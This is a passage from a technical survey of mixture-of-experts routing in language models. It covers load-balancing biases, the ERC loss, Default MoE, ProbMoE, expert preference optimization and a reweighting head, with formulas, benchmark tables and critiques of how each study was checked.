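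Han and Zhong also analyze scores that vary randomly from batch to batch. They bound how far the biases can fall short of the best fixed ones over time, assuming that the score distributions never change. For this result, they replace the original rule with one whose steps depend on the size of the error and shrink during training.

In a real model, the scores change as the router learns, and the bias can lag behind. Hernanz measured this delay in small models trained with Muon, an optimizer that many recent MoE models use instead of the more common AdamW. Early in training, the router in the first MoE layer tended to score the same experts highest for every token, and the gap between the highest and lowest average expert scores reached 0.64 to 0.99. With u = 0.001, the difference between two biases can change by at most 0.002 per step, so a gap of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to cancel.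 In the meantime, the busiest expert received four to seven times its even share of tokens on average.

Making the bias change four times faster removed most of this overload. Subtracting the average input from each token's vector before it reached the router removed nearly all of it, but changed the loss by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps. The overload therefore did little harm to predictions in these models, although it could have slowed training if the experts had been on separate processors.

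Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing instead of the fixed step. The method measures how far each expert's scores fell above or below the level needed for selection, then sets the expert's bias to the value at which it would have received about the right number of tokens. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that this leaves no step size to tune.

### What balancing can't tell the router

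After training the OLMoE model on code with biases that balance load across experts, Hou and Yurtsever set the biases to zero and tested the model again without changing anything else. Perplexity fell by 0.9 to 1.8 percent on code and by 2.2 to 2.6 percent on the earlier text, but the load became very uneven. On average, the experts favored by the router's own scores predicted better than the ones the biases had substituted. Hou and Yurtsever don't recommend removing the biases in practice, because doing so makes the load uneven.

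Balancing can't correct a poor choice of expert either, because neither the LBL nor the bias depends on what an unselected expert would have predicted. Suppose the router sends one token to expert 1 and another to expert 2, but each expert would have predicted the other's token better. Swapping the tokens would improve both predictions but leave every expert's load unchanged, so the next bias update would be the same.

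## Correcting which experts are chosen and how they are weighted

A router can balance load perfectly and still choose the wrong experts for a token or weight their outputs incorrectly. Engineers can correct this during pretraining, while the experts can still adapt, or afterward, by changing only the router or the weighting. Correcting it afterward takes far less compute but can use only what the experts have already learned.

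### Matching experts to their router vectors

An ordinary router has no access to the experts' parameters and learns what each one is good for by trial and error. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, propose a loss that compares the two directly, the expert-router coupling (ERC) loss. A token gets a high router score for an expert when it points in a similar direction to that expert's router vector, so the vector can stand in for the tokens that the expert receives. At each training step, the program does the following in every MoE layer:

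1. It copies each expert's router vector and multiplies every coordinate of the copy by a random number near 1, to imitate the variation among real tokens. It limits the range of these numbers so that each copy stays closer to its own router vector than to any other.
2. It multiplies each copy by the first input matrix of every expert and measures the length of the result. M_ij is the response of expert j to the copy of router vector i.
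3. It adds a penalty wherever a mismatched pair responds too strongly compared with a matched one:

$$L_{\mathrm{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\max(M_{ij}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)+\max(M_{ji}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)\Big]$$

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strict the loss is. Suppose a layer has two experts with these responses:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of router vector 1 | 3 | 2 |
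| Copy of router vector 2 | 4 | 5 |

With α = 1, the only problem is that expert 1 responds more strongly to the copy of router vector 2 than to the copy of its own. The excess is 1, and dividing by N² gives a loss of 0.25. With α = 0.5, mismatched responses must stay below half the matched ones, and the loss rises to 1.125. Training can lower it by changing the router vectors, the experts or both.

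The loss adds computation that depends on the number of experts, not the amount of text. A layer with 64 experts needs 4,096 responses per step, while each batch in the main experiment had 3 million tokens. Lv and colleagues estimated a slowdown of about 0.2 percent for that model and measured 0.8 percent for one with 256 experts. The finished model runs at its usual speed because the loss is used only during training.

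The ERC loss was tested by training models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with and without it. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was higher with the loss, but by at most two or three points, since the plotted scores all lie between 54 and 56.5 percent. The table gives results for a pair of models with 15 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Ordinary MoE | With ERC loss | Gain |
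|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.2% | 64.6% | 1.4 |
| C-Eval | 67.5% | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.0% | 31.9% | 0.9 |
| AGI-Eval | 42.0% | 44.2% | 2.2 |
| BBH | 44.3% | 45.6% | 1.3 |
| MATH | 25.7% | 26.1% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 45.2% | 45.8% | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.1% | 1.9 |

The model with the ERC loss did better on all eight benchmarks, but the comparison involves only one training run of each kind. The gains were smallest on the two mathematics tests, and the GSM8K gain is well within the error from the choice of questions (about 1.4 points for each score). Lv and colleagues searched for the best α for this model and chose 0.5. If they used the same benchmarks to choose it, the gains are slightly inflated.

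### Is a strong response the right target?

The ERC loss rewards experts for responding strongly to their own tokens, but a strong response can push a prediction in the wrong direction. The loss is also another internal signal, so it could improve without making the model better.

The best evidence in its favor comes from a third model, which had no router and chose the experts with the strongest responses to each token. It was more accurate than the ordinary MoE model, and the model with the ERC loss had accuracy between the two. Response strength therefore seems to contain information that ordinary router scores lack. The model without a router took 1.6 times as long to train, so Lv and colleagues wanted a faster-training substitute.

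A lower or stricter ERC loss isn't always better. Removing the random changes in step 1 reduced accuracy considerably. The researchers conclude that the experts had matched the router vectors too exactly, in a way that didn't carry over to real tokens. Stricter matching, set by a lower α, also reduced accuracy. With 64 experts, α = 1 worked best, although every value from 0.4 to 1 beat the ordinary model.

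A model could also lower the loss without matching anything by shrinking all its router vectors, which would shrink every term in the loss. But the measured difference in length was too small to be the main explanation. The vectors were on average 1 to 14 percent shorter in models trained with the ERC loss, while the loss rounded to 0.00 in all 12 layers, compared with 0.15 to 0.87 in the ordinary model.

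Part of the benefit might come from undoing damage caused by the load-balancing loss (LBL), which both models used. According to *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, the LBL's gradient pushes every router vector along every token, so the vectors accumulate a shared component and the match between routers and experts breaks down. But the router vectors in Lv and colleagues' ordinary model were still nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.15, which counts against this explanation. Training both kinds of model with a bias instead of the LBL would show whether the explanation is right.

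The ERC loss can improve benchmark accuracy, but the improvement may not come from better choices of experts. A more direct test would run counterfactual routes in models trained with and without the loss, and check whether the loss makes the router's own route compare better with the alternatives on difficult tokens.

### Giving the router a signal about experts that did not run

The ERC loss compares experts with router vectors, but it does not measure what an unselected expert would have done for a particular token. Running every expert during training would provide this information but remove the compute savings that make MoE models attractive.

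Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, use a cheap approximation. Their method, Default MoE, keeps a running average of each expert's outputs and substitutes it whenever the expert doesn't run. With a softmax over all the experts, the gradient for the score of an unselected expert j becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j\,\nabla_y L\cdot(\hat E_j - y)$$

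where Ê_j is the running average and y is the layer's output, including the substitutes. Suppose expert 4 usually outputs 3, the layer outputs 2, and the loss falls as the output rises. Training will raise expert 4's score, which is right if the expert would have output 6 on this token but wrong if it would have output −6.

Each substitute is an average over the tokens that the router sent to an expert, but it is used for tokens that the router didn't send there. Panda and colleagues argue that the errors in the substitutes average out to zero, which would be true if each average covered all tokens. Because it doesn't, the method can teach the router what an expert usually does, but not which unusual tokens the expert would handle well.

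The team trained models with two billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. With one of eight experts running per token, average accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose from 46.9 to 47.9 percent. With four of 32 running, it rose only from 49.4 to 49.5 percent, well within the error. Training slowed by less than 2 percent.

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead samples the experts during training, using the router's scores to assign a probability to every possible set of k experts. Suppose three experts have selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and two run at a time. Top-k selection would always run experts 1 and 2. Conditioned on choosing exactly two, ProbMoE samples that pair 71 percent of the time and includes expert 3 the other 29 percent. The gradient then passes through each expert's overall chance of selection, which depends on all the scores. After training, the model uses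 the most probable set, so it runs as fast as it would with top-k selection.

The table gives results from fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE on five tasks. DenseMixer is a method that runs every expert during training.

| Training of the router | GSM8K | Law | Translation | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary top-k | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
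| Default MoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

Freezing the router worked better than ordinary training on four of the five tasks, so a new method that beats ordinary training may only be avoiding the harm that ordinary training does. ProbMoE beat the frozen router clearly on translation and summaries and slightly on law, but did not beat it on mathematics or code. On OLMoE, the frozen router was better than ordinary training on only two tasks, and ProbMoE beat the frozen router on all five.

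Small differences in this table don't mean much, because Zhao and colleagues took the other methods' scores from DenseMixer's published results instead of rerunning those methods. Their comparison of ProbMoE's components is more reliable. On GSM8K with OLMoE, ProbMoE averaged 50.2 percent over three seeds. Keeping the sampling but replacing its gradient with DenseMixer's lowered the average to 46.6 percent, so sampling alone doesn't explain the gain.

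Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader use of the experts. That explanation is incomplete at best, because DenseMixer also beat ordinary training on all five tasks, including translation, where its routing stayed concentrated on a few experts.

*Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing signal from a trained dense model. It builds a second router from that model's internal representations and teaches the MoE router to imitate it. This improved accuracy on two image-classification datasets. The second router provides a target for every expert from the start of training, but that target doesn't depend on what the MoE's own experts would output.

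*Learning to Orchestrate Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) combines several trained image models and measures the usefulness of each directly, by removing it and recording how much the loss changes. The router learns from these differences. The measurement takes little compute because the image models are frozen, so only a small output network has to run again for each candidate. In a language model, changing an early MoE layer would mean rerunning all the later layers.

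Training a router directly on the estimated usefulness of its tokens can also make the language model worse. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) found this when it added auxiliary losses to routers that decide which tokens are worth extra computation. The paper suggests that the ordinary loss may already have provided enough guidance, and that the extra losses restricted what the router could learn. The result may depend on how the researchers defined and weighted usefulness, but it is a reason to check the language-modeling loss separately after adding any such term.

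### Teaching the last router to prefer better routes

Yoon and colleagues measured usefulness by running alternative routes in a finished language model. Their repair, Expert Preference Optimization (EPO), changes only the router in the last MoE layer, where testing a route doesn't require rerunning any later MoE layers. The router has less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. Training uses about 2,200 correct solutions to difficult MATH problems, which the model wrote itself:

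1. The program selects hard tokens, defined as those with a cross-entropy above 0.1. This means that the model gave the actual next token a probability below about 90 percent.
2. For each one, it samples and runs alternative routes as in the counterfactual test (32 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16 in GPT-OSS-20B) and records their cross-entropies.
3. If the best alternative beats the current route, it trains the router to prefer that alternative. Otherwise it skips the token.

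The training loss adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Because both routes have the same number of experts, it depends only on the experts that differ. Let D be the total score of the experts found only in the better route, minus the total score of those found only in the current one. The loss is

$$\ell = -\Delta\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(D - D_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

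where Δ is the improvement in cross-entropy, σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1 and D_ref is the value of D under the original router. Suppose the current route is experts 1, 2 and 3, the better route is 1, 2 and 7, and switching lowers cross-entropy by 0.4. At the start of training, the gradient is −0.02 for expert 7's score and +0.02 for expert 3's, so training raises the first and lowers the second. The scores of experts 1 and 2 receive no gradient from this pair.

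Yoon and colleagues tested both models on 60 problems from the AIME competition and 30 from HMMT, with 160 attempts per problem. They report pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. If c of n attempts were correct, the estimate for a problem is

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

A model that solves a problem in 8 of 160 attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent and a pass@10 of about 41 percent. A few more correct attempts can therefore raise pass@K substantially on hard problems.

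The curves for the original and updated models were close, but the updated models did slightly better at most values of K. The 95 percent intervals did not overlap over part of the range. These intervals account only for randomness in the attempts, with the problems and the trained router held fixed, so a second training run or another set of problems could easily give a different result.

The next table helps explain where the improvement came from. Its middle column keeps the original model's text and changes only the router.

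| | Original router, original text | New router, original text | New router, its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile tokens | 9.8% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Router's route ranked first on fragile tokens | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Probability of the next token on fragile tokens | 37.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Gap to the best route on fragile tokens | 19.2 points | 21.9 points | 20.5 points |
| Router's route ranked first on confident tokens | 42.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |

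Most of the fall in fragile tokens happened only when the model wrote new text. On the original text, the average next-token probability across all three groups of tokens was 89.6 percent before the update and about 89.8 percent after it. EPO raised the rank of the router's choices on fragile tokens, but the gap between those choices and the best route grew. The groups contain slightly different tokens before and after the update, so the changes within them are hard to interpret.

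The fall in rank on confident tokens hardly matters because nearly any route works on them. The probability of the next token there fell only from 99.5 to 99.4 percent.

Yoon and colleagues call EPO a minimal existence check rather than a method for improving routing. They argue that if such a small change to one router can improve results, some errors must come from poor routing rather than from weak experts. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment does not control for training on the model's own correct solutions, which might have helped even without comparing routes. Fine-tuning the same router on the same solutions with ordinary cross-entropy would separate the two effects.

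They recommend using the idea in pretraining by running a few sampled alternatives alongside each chosen route and including their cross-entropies in the loss. It is still unclear whether the extra computation would be practical at full scale.

### Changing the weights but not the route

Li leaves the choice of experts alone and corrects only how the layer combines their outputs. The method, fixed-dispatch adaptive aggregation, adds a small network, or head, that runs after the selected experts. Its inputs are the token's vector, the experts' outputs and identities, the layer and the original gate weights. For each selected expert, the head predicts an adjustment a_j and calculates a new weight:

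$$g'_j = G\,\frac{g_j\,e^{a_j}}{\sum_{l \in S} g_l\,e^{a_l}}$$

where G is the total weight of the selected experts, which stays the same. With original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adjustments of 0, 0 and 1, the new weights are 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405. All the adjustments are zero at the start, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

The head has 301,313 parameters, and Li trained it on next-token prediction with the rest of OLMoE frozen. Li's earlier attempts to predict each expert's usefulness had failed. One network with 810,000 parameters was trained on measured counterfactual results, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.036 with actual usefulness, and following them raised cross-entropy by 0.003. Another predictor had a correlation of only 0.008, even though its inputs included the model's internal states for the text that followed.

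Li attributes these failures to the model's stored states. However, the first network had only 512 training examples, and the text that follows should contain most of what determines an expert's usefulness. The failures may therefore be due as much to how the predictors were trained as to the information available to them.

The head trained on next-token prediction did much better. After training on WikiText, it lowered cross-entropy on new WikiText passages by 0.152, a 14 percent reduction in perplexity. Changing only the last layer worked about as well as changing four layers. However, the same head raised cross-entropy by 0.017 on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, and a developer who tested it only on WikiText would have missed this.

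Li then trained the head on equal amounts of WikiText and C4. The table shows the change in cross-entropy, averaged over three seeds, compared with two controls. The static control learns one fixed adjustment for each expert. The shuffled control applies the head's weights for one token to another token in the same passage.

| Weights | WikiText | C4 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.194 | −0.005 | −0.061 |
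| Static adjustments | −0.043 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| Shuffled | +0.004 | +0.018 | −0.001 |

The mixed training removed the harm on C4, and the head also helped on Penn Treebank, which Li had not used in training. The controls show that most of the benefit depended on adjusting the weights for each token.

Part of the large gain on WikiText and Penn Treebank could come from the head learning to predict their format, since both put spaces around punctuation and ordinary web text doesn't. Training a similarly small network elsewhere in the model on the same text would show whether reweighting experts has any special advantage. The test passages were only 96 tokens long, so the result may differ when the model has more context.

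The benefit was much smaller in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Cross-entropy fell by 0.017 on WikiText and 0.008 on Penn Treebank, and didn't change significantly on C4. That experiment used one training seed and 128 passages from each dataset.

Another way to change the weights is to average those produced by several routers. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) tested this in small networks that run every expert on every input. Adding routers lowered validation loss on three of four tasks, by up to about 10 percent, with little benefit beyond 16 routers. Veselý and Jitaru judge that the extra computation in training offsets the gain.

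### Confirming that a correction worked

The three main repairs correct different things. The ERC loss has to be part of pretraining, and it changes the experts as well as the router. EPO changes which experts run in one layer, and the head changes only how much each one contributes. The results don't show which repair is best, because the researchers used different models and measured different outcomes.

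The studies also differ in how thoroughly they rule out other explanations for their gains.

| Check | ERC loss | EPO | Reweighting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched test data | Unclear for the choice of α | Yes | Yes |
| Second domain | Yes | No, only mathematics | Yes |
| Static baseline | No, but a simpler loss | No | Yes |
| Shuffled control | No | No | Yes |
| Several training seeds | No | No | Three for OLMoE, one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
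| Task accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |

Test data is untouched only if it played no part in choosing settings or checkpoints. Li met this standard by selecting the head on separate passages and fixing it before the final test. Testing on a second domain then shows whether the correction has merely adapted the model to its training text. EPO's training and test problems were separate but all mathematical, so the updated router might do worse on code or conversation.

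A static baseline tests whether the correction needs to respond to individual tokens. For the head, the baseline was a fixed adjustment for each expert. For EPO, an equivalent would be a fixed bias on each expert's score, fitted to the same solutions. Lv and colleagues compared the ERC loss with a simpler loss that makes router vectors perpendicular, and the simpler loss gave only limited gains. In fine-tuning, the frozen router in the ProbMoE comparison is an equally useful baseline.

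A shuffled control keeps the overall size and variety of the changes but breaks their connection to the tokens. EPO could also include this control by training the router on a better route found for a different token. If results improved just as much, the comparisons between routes would not explain the improvement.

The number of seeds matters most when the gain is small. The head's gain on WikiText varied by only about 0.003 between seeds, so a gain of 0.152 is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in pass@K from EPO are much smaller relative to the likely variation, and they come from a single training run for each model. Repeating the update on GPT-OSS-20B would be easy, since it took about 20 minutes on one processor.

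Li evaluated the head only on cross-entropy, which can fall without the model's generated answers improving. The most important missing test is task accuracy. Mathematics and code would be good places to start, because a few uncertain tokens can decide whether an answer is correct.

The baseline model should also have the best ordinary training available. Panda and colleagues found that earlier routing methods lost much of their advantage when the baseline counted expert load over the whole batch, a simple change that takes little compute. Otherwise, researchers may credit a complicated repair with fixing a problem that better load balancing would have solved.

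Any repair that changes the selected experts can also change their load. EPO's loss has no balancing term, so an engineer who uses it should remeasure the load in the last layer before deploying the model. The head can't unbalance the load in its own layer, but it adds computation for every token, and Li did not measure how much it slows the model.
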